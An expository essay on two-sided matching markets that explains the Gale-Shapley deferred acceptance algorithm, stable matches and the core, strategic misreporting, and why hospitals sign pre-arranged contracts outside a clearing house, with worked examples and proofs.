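# The core of the Gale-Shapley deferred acceptance mechanism, and why agents sign contracts outside a clearing house

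## Matching markets, clearing houses and side contracts

In a two-sided matching market, participants fall into two separate groups, each participant looks for a partner in the other group, and a partnership forms only if both partners agree to it. New doctors and hospitals form such a market, as do students and colleges, law graduates and judges, and men and women who want to marry. In some of these markets a central body, the *clearing house*, collects rankings from both sides and works out who goes where. The theory behind the best-known clearing houses began with *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 2013; first published in 1962). It showed that the two sides can always be paired so that no group of participants could do better by pairing up among themselves. Such a match is called *stable*. Arnosti, Immorlica and Lucier (2015), in *The (Non)-Existence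 of Stable Mechanisms in Incomplete Information Environments*, point out that Canadian law students and American gastroenterologists signed early contracts even though their clearing houses produced stable matches, which ought to leave nobody with a reason to go around the clearing house.

In the wheat market, the price rises until buyers want no more than sellers offer, and sellers do not care who buys. College admissions differ because colleges care whom they admit. The Economist (2012) observed that colleges select students by grades, test scores and diversity, while students consider more than cost, so no price balances supply and demand. *Bipartite choices* (LiCalzi, 2022), an essay on the history of Gale and Shapley's 1962 paper, takes as its theme a remark from the 2012 Nobel award speech that it is not enough to choose, and one must also be chosen.

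In many entry-level job markets nobody bargains over the wage, so it does not work like the price of wheat. Alvin Roth reports in *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* (1984) that when American hospitals set up their clearing house around 1950, each customarily fixed the duties and salary of a post in advance and did not negotiate them with individual candidates. Applicants then weigh the salary alongside other features of the job, such as the hospital's reputation. Even where prices can adjust freely, a market for indivisible goods usually clears at a range of prices, from the best for buyers to the best for sellers, as Shapley and Martin Shubik found in the early 1970s.

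### Two workers and two firms

The smallest market that shows all the basic concepts has two workers, 1 and 2, and two firms, A and B, each with one position. Every participant has a *preference list*, which ranks possible partners and the option of staying alone. Any partner ranked below staying alone is unacceptable. In the two versions of the market below, each participant prefers either partner to staying alone.

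| | Shared tastes | Opposed tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | A, then B | A, then B |
| Worker 2 | A, then B | B, then A |
| Firm A | 1, then 2 | 2, then 1 |
| Firm B | 1, then 2 | 1, then 2 |

A *match* assigns each worker to a firm or to no firm, and gives no firm more workers than it has places. In the market with shared tastes, a match could put worker 1 at B and worker 2 at A. But worker 1 would rather be at A, and A would rather have worker 1. These two form a *blocking pair*: two agents who each prefer the other to the partner, or the empty place, that the match gives them. Gale and Shapley called such a match unstable because the two could leave it and pair with each other. A *stable match* has no blocking pair, and nobody in it would rather be unmatched. In this market, the stable match puts worker 1 at A and worker 2 at B. Worker 2 still prefers A and B still prefers worker 1,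 but A and worker 1 prefer each other.

A *coalition* is any group of participants, from a single worker to the whole market. The *core* is the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on by making arrangements among its own members. The rules of the market determine what a coalition can arrange, and here a worker and a firm may match if and only if both agree. When each firm has one place, only single agents and pairs need to be checked, because any larger group whose members all gain must contain a pair who both gain or someone who would rather be alone. The core is therefore the same as the set of stable matches, as Roth (2007) notes in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*.

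When two workers and two firms have opposed tastes, so that each worker's favourite firm ranks that worker last, there are two stable matches. In one, both workers get their favourite firms and have no reason to move. In the other, both firms get their favourite workers and have no reason to let them go. Gale and Shapley used a market like this to show that no assignment can satisfy everyone. In the match that favours the firms, both workers would gain by trading jobs, but the trade needs the firms' consent, and both firms would refuse. A match in the core can therefore leave half the market with its last choice. It guarantees only that no worker and firm would both prefer each other to their assigned partners.

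A larger market always has a stable match, whatever the preference lists, but this is not obvious. Gale began working on the problem after a *New Yorker* article of September 1960 described the admissions office at Yale, whose staff had to guess how many of the students they admitted would enroll. He couldn't find a proof, so he wrote to Shapley, a friend from their student days at Princeton, who received the letter at noon on 11 October and, by LiCalzi's account, had posted a proof by four o'clock. The proof uses a procedure called *deferred acceptance*, in which one side proposes and the other holds its best offer without commitment until proposals stop. Their seven-page paper of 1962 ended by suggesting that some of its ideas might be useful in college admissions. Neither man knew that American hospitals had been assigning interns by a similar procedure for ten years. Gale learned of it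 in 1975 from a physician who had heard him lecture, and in 1984 Roth proved that the hospitals' procedure always produces the same match as deferred acceptance with the hospitals proposing. Shapley and Roth shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2012, four years after Gale died.

### What a clearing house does

A clearing house replaces the last step of hiring, the making and accepting of offers. Applicants still apply and go to interviews, and hospitals still look into their records. Both sides then submit ranked lists of their preferences by a fixed date, and the clearing house applies a *mechanism*, which is a rule, possibly random, that turns preferences into a match. By 2007 Roth had listed more than three dozen labour markets that used the design he and Elliott Peranson had made for American doctors, a version of deferred acceptance in which the applicants propose.

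Markets without a clearing house show why people might want one. *Jumping the Gun* (Roth and Xing, 1994) traces the history of several dozen markets, most of them for people entering a profession, where an employer can sign a contract long before the job begins. Each employer would like to hire late, when it knows the candidates' final grades, but also a little earlier than its rivals, so hiring dates get earlier from year to year. By 1944, American hospitals were hiring interns two years ahead. This drift towards hiring before relevant information is available is called *unraveling*. Employers hire for needs they can only guess at, and candidates commit themselves to a specialty or a city before they know much about either. Unraveling also happens outside labour markets. The organisers of American college football bowls, games played after the regular season, used to pick their teams well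 before the season ended, and so before anyone knew which teams were best. The sport's governing body tried to set an earliest date but gave up, despite its powers of enforcement.

Unraveling usually comes with *exploding offers*, which expire before the recipient can compare them with others. Employers make these offers because their second and third choices may sign elsewhere while the first choice is deciding. Some American law students who applied for clerkships with judges reported that they had to accept or refuse on the spot.

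Many professions tried setting a common date for offers as a remedy, but this tends to move the scramble to the last few hours before the deadline. Clinical psychologists in the United States ran their market for interns by telephone. Employers called with offers from nine in the morning on "selection day", and a candidate who received a better offer had to call the previous employer at once and decline. This was nearly deferred acceptance by hand, except that it stopped at four in the afternoon even if employers still had offers to make. There was never quite enough time, so employers began asking candidates beforehand to promise to accept if called that morning. In 1999 the profession adopted a clearing house.

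Flexible pay does not prevent a market from unraveling into early contracts. Roth and Xing found unraveling both in the market for new lawyers at large firms, which can set salaries freely, and in the market for federal clerkships, where judges cannot. Whether early acceptances are binding does seem to matter. In the *Market Culture* laboratory experiment, inefficient early contracting appeared when firms could make exploding offers and applicants could not go back on an acceptance.

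A clearing house gathers the whole market at one time and processes the offers quickly by computer. If it uses deferred acceptance with applicants proposing, they can also safely list their true preferences. But employers may still be tempted to hire before it runs. Roth and Xing describe markets in which employers moved their real recruiting ahead of the clearing house by taking on students for summer internships or, in some medical specialties, "audition electives". These lasted weeks or months, and former interns came to make up a large share of the new staff at some employers.

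### Lying, swapping and signing early

Participants who expect a poor result from a clearing house can respond in three different ways, though people often call all of them "gaming the system."

Agents can lie on their lists. Suppose that, in the market with opposed tastes, the clearing house chooses the stable match that the workers prefer, so firm A gets worker 1, its second choice. If A instead submits a list with only worker 2 on it, the only stable match for the submitted lists gives A its favourite, worker 2, and sends worker 1 to B. If the clearing house chooses the stable match that the firms prefer, a worker can gain by lying in the same way. Roth used this example to prove that no mechanism that always produces a stable match can make honesty the best policy for everyone. Deferred acceptance does make honesty the best policy for the proposing side when each of its members can have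 only one partner. An agent who lies in this way still takes part in the clearing house and accepts its result, and the lie changes only the lists used to compute the match.

Agents can wait for the result and then swap partners. The Gale-Shapley theorem of 1962 covers this case. Once the match is public, a worker can contact every firm they ranked above the one assigned, but if the match is stable, each of those firms will prefer the worker it already has. This guarantee holds for the preferences on the submitted lists. If some lists were false, or if preferences have changed since, a blocking pair may exist.

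Agents can also sign a *side contract*, a binding agreement to match made outside the clearing house before it runs. The signers weigh a certain partner against the one they expect from the clearing house, and how well they can predict that match depends on what they know. Economists distinguish three stages. *Ex post*, an agent knows all preferences; at the *interim* stage, only its own; *ex ante*, only the probabilities of all preferences, including its own. If everyone knows all preferences and the signers deal only with each other, they can work out the clearing house's match in advance, and by the old theorem they cannot all gain by signing. The theorem no longer applies if either condition fails. Workers and firms unsure of one another's preferences cannot predict the match. A hospital with several places can sign a *pre-arranged match* with one applicant and fill its remaining places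 through the clearing house. It then deals with others besides that applicant, and the contract changes the market left for the clearing house to match.

To compare a partner with a forecast, we also need a way to rank lotteries. Suppose the clearing house will give a worker the first choice or the third, with even odds, and the second-choice firm offers a contract today. Whether to sign depends on the worker's tolerance for risk, which a preference list does not show. Arnosti and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, *stochastic dominance*. One lottery over partners dominates another if, for every rank n, it gives at least as high a chance of a partner ranked n or better, and a higher chance for some n. The sure second choice does not dominate the clearing house lottery, because it gives no chance of the first choice. A contract with an even chance of the first or second choice would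 dominate it, and any worker who believed those odds would sign, whatever their tolerance for risk.

Arnosti and colleagues also assume that the clearing house sees everyone's true preferences. Real clearing houses do not, but the assumption rules out lying, so any gain from an early contract comes from its timing alone. Their other major assumption is that the contract is binding. A worker who could back out would be free to look again once the match came out. They think one reason so many clearing houses survive may be that there is no way to make such contracts binding.

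## How deferred acceptance produces a match no coalition can improve on

When the workers propose, deferred acceptance runs as follows.

1. Every worker proposes to the first firm on their list.
2. Each firm compares its new proposals with the worker it already holds, if any. It holds the best acceptable one and rejects the rest.
3. Every worker whom a firm has just rejected proposes to the next acceptable firm on their list.
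4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no rejected worker has a firm left to ask. Each firm then hires the worker it holds.

Preference lists must be strict, so an agent who likes two partners equally has to put them in some order first. Here is a market with three workers and three firms that each have one place.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | firm 1 | firm 2 | firm 3 |
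| Worker 2 | firm 1 | firm 3 | firm 2 |
| Worker 3 | firm 3 | firm 1 | firm 2 |
| Firm 1 | worker 1 | worker 2 | worker 3 |
| Firm 2 | worker 1 | worker 3 | worker 2 |
| Firm 3 | worker 3 | worker 1 | worker 2 |

In the first round, workers 1 and 2 propose to firm 1, and worker 3 proposes to firm 3. Firm 1 holds worker 1 and rejects worker 2. In the second round, worker 2 proposes to firm 3, which prefers worker 3 and rejects worker 2. In the third round, worker 2 proposes to firm 2, which has no other proposals and holds worker 2. The procedure stops, and each worker goes to the firm with the same number.

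Worker 2 and firm 2 have each ended up with their last choice, but no other match is stable. Worker 1 and firm 1 are each other's favourites, so they block any match that separates them, and the same goes for worker 3 and firm 3. That rules out the other five of the six ways to pair everyone off. (The same market returns in a later section, where the agents do not yet know their preferences and two of them gain by signing early.)

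Deferred acceptance depends on firms holding proposals instead of accepting them immediately. If each firm had to hire its best proposer on the spot, a worker rejected in the first round could propose to a second firm and find the place filled, even though that firm preferred them to the person it had just hired. The worker and the second firm would then be a blocking pair. Boston once used this kind of immediate acceptance to assign children to its public schools, and according to Echenique, Immorlica and Vazirani in *Two-Sided Markets*, it led to a great deal of guessing and gaming by families.

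Deferred acceptance produces the same match whatever order students apply in, so they do not have to apply in rounds. Dubins and Freedman (1981), in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, imagine the universities lined up in a room while the students wait in the hall. One student at a time enters and applies, and any student a university turns away goes back to the hall to wait for another turn.

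### Why it stops and why the result is stable

No worker proposes to the same firm twice, so the procedure must end. With n workers, n firms and no unacceptable partners, Gale and Shapley give a limit of n² − 2n + 2 rounds. Once a firm has a proposal, it always holds one, so it can reject at most n − 1 workers. The procedure ends when the last firm without a proposal gets one, and that firm never rejects anybody. The other n − 1 firms therefore make at most (n − 1)² rejections in total. Every round except the last contains at least one rejection, so there are at most (n − 1)² + 1 = n² − 2n + 2 rounds. The limit for three workers and three firms is five, and the market above took three. Gale and Shapley also give an example with four on each side that takes ten rounds, the most possible.

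As the rounds pass, workers move down their lists and firms move up theirs, because a firm lets go of a worker only for one it prefers. Suppose a worker would rather be at firm f than where the procedure put them. Workers propose in order of preference, so this worker must have already proposed to f and been rejected. Either f found the worker unacceptable or it had someone it preferred, and in the second case it ends up with someone at least as good as that person. So f does not want this worker, and the two are not a blocking pair. Nobody has an unacceptable partner either, because workers never propose to firms they find unacceptable and firms never hold workers they find unacceptable, so the match is stable.

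In the example, worker 2 would like to move to firm 1 or firm 3, but each has already rejected worker 2 for its favourite worker.

This argument works for any preference lists, but it needs a market with two sides. Gale and Shapley showed this with four boys who have to share two rooms. The first boy likes the second best, the second likes the third best, the third likes the first best, and all three rank the fourth boy last. Whoever rooms with the fourth boy wants to leave, and one of the other two would rather room with him than with his current roommate, so no pairing is stable. A stable match may also not exist in a market with three sides. Cho (2016), in *Two-Sided Matching Theory*, gives an example, due to Alkan, in which men, women and children must form families of three, and in every arrangement some man, woman and child would all prefer to form a family together.

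### The best stable match for one side is the worst for the other

Many markets have more than one stable match, and which one deferred acceptance produces depends on who proposes. Gale and Shapley give an example with three agents on each side, which can be described as workers and firms. Worker 1 ranks the firms A, B, C, worker 2 ranks them B, C, A, and worker 3 ranks them C, A, B. Each firm ranks last the worker who ranks it first: A ranks the workers 2, 3, 1, B ranks them 3, 1, 2, and C ranks them 1, 2, 3. One stable match gives all the workers their first choice and all the firms their last. Another does the reverse, and a third gives everybody their second choice. Whichever side proposes gets its first choices after a single round, so the procedure never produces the third match.

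Deferred acceptance always gives each proposer the best partner they could have in any stable match. A firm is *achievable* for a worker if at least one stable match pairs them. It is enough to show that a firm never rejects a worker for whom it is achievable, because workers propose in order of preference and so stop at their best achievable firm.

Suppose that up to some point no worker has been rejected by an achievable firm, and that firm f now rejects worker w in favour of worker v. Worker v prefers f to every firm except those that have already rejected v, and by assumption none of those is achievable for v. If a stable match paired w with f, v would have some other achievable firm in that match and would prefer f to it. Since f prefers v to w, v and f would block the match, so it could not be stable. Firm f was therefore never achievable for w. The same reasoning applies to each rejection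 in turn, so no worker is ever rejected by an achievable firm.

When every worker gets their best achievable firm, every firm gets its worst achievable worker. Suppose instead that firm f has worker w in this match but a worse worker in some other stable match. In that other match, w is not at f but would prefer to be, since f is w's best achievable firm. Firm f would also prefer w to the worker it has, so the two would block the other match, which contradicts its stability.

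The same workers and firms find partners whichever side proposes. A worker left unmatched in the workers' best match has no achievable firm, so that worker is unmatched in every other stable match too. The workers' best match therefore fills at least as many jobs as any other stable match, and by the same reasoning so does the firms' best match. The two matches must fill the same number of jobs, and the same workers and firms find partners in every stable match.

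How much the choice matters in practice depends on how many stable matches there are. Shorrer, Hassidim and Romm (2018) review evidence that there are usually few. In the American clearing house for doctors, only a small fraction of participants would have a different partner in another stable match. Simulations in which people submit short lists give similar results.

No unstable match would be better for all the workers, as the running example shows. Worker 2 found a place in the last round, at firm 2, to which nobody else had proposed. A match that was better for worker 2 would have to send worker 1 or worker 3 to firm 2, or leave firm 2 empty and one of them without a job. Either way, another worker would do worse. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proves the general result that no match, stable or not, is strictly better for every proposer than the one deferred acceptance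 produces. However, some proposers can sometimes be made better off while the others stay where they are.

### Why the stable matches are the core

When each firm has one place, the core is the set of stable matches, as noted in the previous section. In the proof, a coalition improves on a match if its members can rematch among themselves so that none loses and at least one gains.

Suppose a coalition could improve on a stable match, so that at least one member gains and none loses. If a worker gains, the worker must have a new firm, because nobody in a stable match prefers being unmatched to their partner. That firm is also in the coalition, since members may match only with each other, so it does not lose. It previously had a different worker or none, and because preferences are strict, it must gain too. The worker and the firm therefore prefer each other to what the stable match gave them,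 which makes them a blocking pair. A stable match has no blocking pairs, so no coalition can improve on it. The same argument applies if the member who gains is a firm.

Conversely, a match that is not stable is outside the core, because either someone in it would rather be unmatched and can improve on it as a coalition of one, or there is a blocking pair that can improve on it as a coalition of two.

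A coalition can break away without the consent of the people it leaves behind. When a worker and a firm leave their current partners for each other, the worker's old employer and the firm's old worker may both be worse off. A match is in the core if no group can improve on it by rematching among its own members.

Ties complicate the result slightly. *Two-Sided Matching* (1990), the standard textbook by Roth and Marilda Sotomayor, has an example with one firm, one place and two workers between whom the firm is indifferent. The match is stable whichever worker gets the job. But the worker without the job can join with the firm and gain while the firm loses nothing, so a coalition can improve on any match in the sense used above. *Core and stability notions in many-to-one matching markets with indifferences* (Bonifacio, Juarez and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even with ties, the stable matches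 are exactly those no coalition can improve on if every member of the coalition has to gain strictly and each firm has one place.

### Employers with several places

A hospital usually wants more than one new doctor, so in the algorithm a hospital with q places holds its q best proposals and rejects the rest. Equivalently, we can split the hospital into q imaginary hospitals with one place each and identical lists, and have every applicant rank them in the same order. The stable matches of the two markets correspond exactly, so a stable match still exists and each side still has a best one.

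The core of such a market depends on how hospitals rank groups of applicants. Economists now usually assume that hospitals have *responsive* preferences, a condition Roth (1985) introduced. A hospital's preferences are responsive if, whenever two groups differ in a single person, it prefers the group with the person it ranks higher, and if it would rather fill a place with an acceptable applicant than leave it empty. Such a hospital prefers its second and fourth choices to its third and fourth, but the condition does not determine whether it prefers its first and fourth choices to its second and third.

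Without such a condition, there may be no stable match. Cho describes a market with two firms and three workers in which one firm would not hire worker 3 alone but most prefers to hire workers 1 and 3 together. In every possible match in this market, some firm and group of workers would leave together. Couples looking for two jobs together cause the same kind of problem, and the American clearing house for doctors has had to deal with them.

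With responsive preferences, the core also depends on whether every member of a coalition has to gain. Suppose three applicants all want to work at a hospital with two places. The hospital ranks them 1, 2, 3, and it would rather have applicants 2 and 3 than applicant 1 alone. If the match gives it applicants 2 and 3, the hospital and applicant 1 are a blocking pair, because the hospital would rather have applicant 1 than applicant 3. But the hospital gains from the change only if it keeps applicant 2, who already has the job and gains nothing. If every member must gain strictly, the hospital cannot form this coalition, so the unstable match is in the core.

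If a coalition needs only that nobody loses and somebody gains, the hospital can include applicant 2, and the match is no longer in the core. Economists call this *weak domination*, and they call it *strong domination* when every member must gain. *The College Admissions Problem Revisited* (Roth and Sotomayor, 1989) uses weak domination, under which the core is again exactly the set of stable matches. Under strong domination, the core contains every stable match but may also contain unstable ones. Weak domination fits hiring better, since a hospital that replaces one doctor does not need to offer the others a raise.

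The proof resembles the one for hospitals with a single place. Suppose that a coalition improves on a stable match and that one of its hospitals gains. If every newcomer were worse than every doctor the hospital gave up, and none were an acceptable addition to an empty place, the hospital could get from its old group to its new one by a series of changes that each made it worse off, so it would not have gained. At least one newcomer is therefore better than a doctor who left, or is an acceptable addition to an empty place. That newcomer changed employer without losing and has strict preferences, so the newcomer gained too. The hospital and the newcomer are then a blocking pair, which contradicts stability. If an applicant gains instead, the applicant's new hospital has a different group and has not lost. It has therefore gained, provided it is never indifferent between two groups, and the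 same argument applies.

In this setting, a clearing house does not need to ask hospitals how they rank whole groups of applicants. As Cho's notes prove, if a hospital does better in one stable match than in another, it prefers everyone it gets in the better match to everyone it gets only in the worse one. For example, if a hospital has two places and ranks four applicants 1 to 4, its stable matches cannot include both the pair 1 and 4 and the pair 2 and 3, so the clearing house never has to make the comparison that responsiveness leaves open. A hospital that fails to fill its places in one stable match gets exactly the same applicants in all the others. This is the *rural hospitals theorem*, named after the hospitals that had trouble filling their posts and hoped a different stable match might send them more doctors.

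When a hospital can fill several places, the proposers lose one guarantee. In the following market from Roth's 1985 paper, hospital A has two places and the other hospitals have one each.

| | Preference list |
|---|---|
| Hospital A (two places) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Hospital B | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Hospital C | 3, 1, 2, 4 |
| Applicant 1 | C, A, B |
| Applicant 2 | B, A, C |
| Applicant 3 | A, C, B |
| Applicant 4 | A, B, C |

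The only stable match gives every applicant their first choice. Hospital A gets applicants 3 and 4, B gets applicant 2 and C gets applicant 1. All three hospitals would do better if A had applicants 2 and 4, B had applicant 1 and C had applicant 3, but that match is unstable because A and applicant 1 would leave it for each other. When each hospital has one place, no match is better for every hospital than their best stable match. Here A has two places, and the unstable match is better for every hospital than the one deferred acceptance produces, even if the hospitals propose.

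In some markets, such as the British market for new doctors, workers as well as employers can have several partners. Konishi and Ünver (2003), in *Credible Group-Stability in General Multi-Partner Matching Problems*, note that in these markets the set of stable matches (those without blocking pairs) and the core under strong domination need not contain each other in either direction.

### What a false list can achieve

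So far we have assumed that agents submit their true preference lists. Around 1981, Dubins and Freedman, and independently Roth, proved that proposers who can each have only one partner never gain by submitting false lists. Echenique and colleagues give a shorter proof based on a lemma about the workers' best stable match. Any other match that makes some group of workers better off has a blocking pair whose worker is outside the group.

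The lemma is easy to prove when the group takes a firm from an outsider. The firm must prefer its old worker to the new one, since otherwise the firm and the new worker would have blocked the original match. The old worker, being outside the group, has not found a better match, so he and his original firm would both rather be matched to each other again. When the group's members only trade firms among themselves, the proof has to follow the last rounds of the algorithm.

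Suppose a worker gains by lying. The resulting match is stable for the submitted lists. By the lemma, it has a blocking pair under the true preferences, and the worker in that pair is not among those who gained, so is not the liar. This worker and the firm in the pair both told the truth, so they would also block the match under the submitted lists, which contradicts its stability.

Dubins and Freedman also showed that a group of proposers who lie together cannot all gain. They at first expected that if one liar gained, another would have to lose, but Gale found a counterexample with three workers proposing to employers. When all three are truthful, the first worker asks for a job that they will eventually lose. This displaces the second worker, who displaces the third, who then takes the job from the first. If the first worker skips that request, they end up with the same job as before,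 and the other two get their first choices. Roth observes that in a similar market, the others could pay the liar a penny, and then all of them would gain.

The side that receives proposals has more to gain from lying. As the previous section showed, no stable mechanism makes telling the truth the best choice for everyone. Roth notes that when there is more than one stable match, an agent who does not get their best achievable partner can usually get that partner by ending their list at that partner, as long as the others tell the truth. When only one stable match exists and everyone has a single place, as in the market with three workers and three firms, no worker or firm can gain by lying, and no group can lie in a way that helps all its members.

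A hospital with several places can gain by lying about its preferences even when there is only one stable match, whichever side proposes. In the market with four applicants, suppose hospital A lists only applicants 1 and 4. It then refuses applicant 3, whom it would have been happy to hire, and applicant 3 turns to C. Hospital C prefers applicant 3 to applicant 1, so it lets applicant 1 go, and applicant 1 turns to A. This replaces A's third choice with its first. Hospitals can also lie about how many places they have, and Tayfun Sönmez proved in 1997 that no stable mechanism always prevents them from gaining this way.

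A mechanism can ensure that nobody gains by lying if it gives up stability. In one that Roth's 1982 paper describes, the workers choose in a fixed order, each taking their favourite firm among those still free. No other match makes someone better off without harming someone else. But in the market with three workers and three firms, worker 2 would take firm 3 before worker 3 could choose. Worker 3 and firm 3 are each other's favourites, so they would have reason to ignore the result.

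### The assumptions behind the theorem

The core equals the set of stable matches for any preferences and any number of participants, but the proof relies on four assumptions about the market.

1. Preferences are known. The clearing house has the true lists, and the members of a coalition know what each of them would get from it and from their own deal.

2. Each agent has one place. With several places and responsive preferences the theorem survives for coalitions that match only among themselves. It does not cover pre-arranged matches.

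3. The terms of each job are fixed, so a worker and a firm can only match or not match. Stable matches can also exist when wages are open, under conditions on how firms value groups of workers, but other results change. *The Large Core of College Admission Markets (2025)* concerns university places that a student can take up with or without state funding. There the set of stable matches can be large, and different ones can place different numbers of students. In Hungary, a stable match that did not award the funding by merit would place 1.9% more applicants than any that did.

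4. The coalition compares its deal with a certain outcome. The proof sets one finished match against another, so it does not apply to a contract that the signers weigh against a lottery.

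## A hospital that hires one applicant before the match

A hospital with several places can sign one applicant and fill the rest through the clearing house. Such a pre-arranged match can benefit both the hospital and the applicant, even when everyone knows everyone's preferences.

In the following market hospital A has two places and the other hospitals have one each.

| | Preference list |
|---|---|
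| Hospital A (two places) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Hospital B | 3, 1, 2, 4 |
| Hospital C | 4, 2, 1, 3 |
| Applicant 1 | B, A, C |
| Applicant 2 | A, C, B |
| Applicant 3 | A, B, C |
| Applicant 4 | A, C, B |

Suppose the applicants propose. Applicants 2, 3 and 4 apply to A, and applicant 1 applies to B. Hospital A holds 2 and 3 and rejects 4, who then applies to C. There are no further rejections, so A gets its second and third choices.

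Now suppose that A signs applicant 4 beforehand and enters the clearing house with one place.

1. Applicants 2 and 3 apply to A, which holds 2 and rejects 3.
2. Applicant 3 applies to B, which prefers 3 to applicant 1 and lets applicant 1 go.
3. Applicant 1 applies to A, which prefers 1 to applicant 2 and lets applicant 2 go.
4. Applicant 2 applies to C, which has a free place because applicant 4 is no longer in the market.

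Hospital A ends up with applicant 1 from the clearing house and applicant 4 from the contract. If its four choices are worth 10, 5, 4 and 3 points to it, its total rises from 9 to 13. Applicant 4 moves from C to A, their first choice, so both signers gain. A's gain depends on how much it values its first choice. If applicant 1 were worth only 5.5 points, A would get 8.5 points with the contract and 9 without it, so it would not sign.

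This does not contradict the theorem about the core, which concerns coalitions that rematch among their own members. To get applicants 1 and 4 in that way, A would need the agreement of applicant 1, who already has their favourite hospital, B. The contract does not require applicant 1 to agree. It makes A turn away applicant 3, who takes applicant 1's place at B, so A becomes the best hospital that applicant 1 can get.

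The contract leaves the other three applicants worse off, as each falls from their first choice to their second. Among the hospitals, B gains its favourite applicant and C loses its own. The new match is also unstable, since applicant 2 would rather be at A, and A would rather have applicant 2 than applicant 4. So once the match is announced, A would like to break its contract. Applicant 4 would have little reason to trust the contract unless it bound the hospital.

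Hospital A could do even better by lying and listing only applicants 1 and 2. The same chain of rejections would then bring it both of them, worth 15 points. But this lie can leave a place empty if the hospital has misjudged the other lists, whereas the contract fills that place in advance. If the hospitals proposed, A would get applicants 1 and 2 anyway and would have no use for a contract with applicant 4.

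### Signing someone who would have come anyway

When the hospitals propose, a different kind of contract can be worth signing. The market from Roth's 1985 paper, in the previous section, is an example. I repeat it here with new letters to distinguish it from the market above.

| | Preference list |
|---|---|
| Hospital X (two places) | a, b, c, d |
| Hospital Y | a, b, c, d |
| Hospital Z | c, a, b, d |
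| Applicant a | Z, X, Y |
| Applicant b | Y, X, Z |
| Applicant c | X, Z, Y |
| Applicant d | X, Y, Z |

Roth showed that the only stable match gives X its two lowest choices, c and d. When hospitals propose, X's own offers lead to this result. X first makes offers to a and b, and both hold them. After a rejects Y, Y makes an offer to b, who prefers Y and drops X. X offers its free place to c, who drops Z for X. Z then makes an offer to a, who drops X for Z, and X has to fill that place with d.

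If X signs d in advance, it has only one place to offer, and it offers it to a. Applicant a rejects Y, which gets b, and Z gets c. X never makes the offer to c that would have led it to lose a, so it ends up with a and d instead of c and d. X prefers this under any responsive preferences. Applicant d goes to X either way, so d loses nothing by signing. Z also gains by getting its favourite, while a and c each fall to their second choice.

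*The welfare effects of pre-arrangements in matching markets* (Afacan, 2013) distinguishes these two kinds of contract. In a *Type-1* pre-arrangement, like the one between X and d, the hospital signs an applicant whom the clearing house would have sent there anyway. In a *Type-2* pre-arrangement, like the one between A and applicant 4, the hospital signs an applicant who would have gone elsewhere.

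Suppose we take the match that the clearing house would have produced, and remove the applicant who signs a Type-1 contract and the place they fill. The remaining match is stable in the smaller market, because any pair that blocked it would also have blocked the original match. If the hospitals propose, the clearing house picks the stable match that is best for hospitals, so no hospital does worse than before and no applicant does better. If the applicants propose, it picks the stable match that is worst for hospitals, so the hospital that signed cannot gain. Afacan likewise finds that hospitals can gain from Type-1 contracts only when hospitals propose, and that these gains come at the expense of the interns. The contracts do not lead to inefficient matches, in which somebody could gain without anybody losing.

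Type-2 contracts can benefit their signers whichever side proposes, and they can produce inefficient matches. Afacan finds no general rule about who else gains or loses. In the first market, every applicant except the signer lost, but another applicant can gain if we add applicant 5, who would accept only hospital C and whom C ranks just behind applicant 4. Without the contract, applicant 5 has no job, because C prefers applicant 4. With it, C hires applicant 5 and then rejects applicant 2, who ends up without a job.

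### Why no stable mechanism prevents it

A clearing house that lets applicants propose is vulnerable to the contract with applicant 4, and one that lets hospitals propose is vulnerable to the contract with d. No other way of choosing among the stable matches removes the problem in all markets. Sönmez (1999), in *Can pre-arranged matches be avoided in two-sided matching markets?*, proved that for every mechanism that always produces a stable match, there is some market in which a hospital and an applicant do better by signing in advance.

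The first market in this section, with one addition, is enough for a proof. That market has exactly two stable matches. In both, applicant 2 is at A and applicant 4 is at C. In one, A also has applicant 1 and B has applicant 3, and in the other those two applicants are swapped. A stable mechanism must choose one of the two matches.

Suppose the mechanism would choose the match that gives A applicants 2 and 3. If A signs applicant 4 before the match, the remaining market has only one stable match, since deferred acceptance gives the same result whichever side proposes. Every stable mechanism therefore sends applicant 1 to A, and A and applicant 4 both gain, as before.

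Suppose instead that the mechanism chooses the match that gives A applicants 1 and 2. Now add a third place at A and a fifth applicant, who ranks the hospitals A, C, B. Every hospital ranks applicant 5 last, and this applicant is worth 2 points to A. The larger market has only one stable match, which gives A applicants 2, 3 and 4, worth 12 points, and sends applicant 5 to C. If A signs applicant 5 in advance, the original market remains, and the mechanism gives A applicants 1 and 2. A's three applicants are then worth 17 points, and applicant 5 gets their first choice, A, instead of C.

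Choosing at random does not remove the incentive to sign early either. Suppose the mechanism gives A applicants 1 and 2 with probability p, and applicants 2 and 3 otherwise. In the original market, A then expects 9 + 6p points, and signing applicant 4 gives it 13, so A gains from the contract if p is below 2/3. In the larger market, signing applicant 5 changes A's expected points from 12 to 11 + 6p, so A gains from that contract if p is above 1/6. For any p, A gains from at least one of the two contracts.

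### Hiding places instead of filling them

When A signs applicant 4, it withdraws a place from the clearing house and fills it with applicant 4. It could instead withdraw the place and leave it empty. In the first market, with applicants proposing, A would then get only applicant 1. The chain of rejections would run as before, except that applicant 4 would be at C, so C would reject applicant 2, who would end up without a job. A's total would rise from 9 points to 10, compared with 13 under the contract.

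*Manipulation via capacities in two-sided matching markets* (Sönmez 1997) proves that every stable mechanism sometimes lets a hospital gain by reporting fewer places than it has. The markets from the last proof, without the fifth applicant, are also enough to prove this. If the mechanism gives hospital A applicants 2 and 3 when A has two places, A gains by reporting one. If the mechanism gives A applicants 1 and 2 instead, A gains by reporting two places when it has three. If A reports all three, the only stable match gives it applicants 2, 3 and 4, worth 12 points, but if it reports two, it gets applicants 1 and 2, worth 15.

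School principals in New York seem to have used both methods at once. Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, quote a deputy chancellor of the city's schools on the system used before the city adopted a stable mechanism. He said a school with room for 100 new ninth-graders might declare only 40 seats and fill the other 60 outside the process. The old mechanism was unstable, so his remark does not show what schools would do under deferred acceptance, but it shows that principals had thought of doing this.

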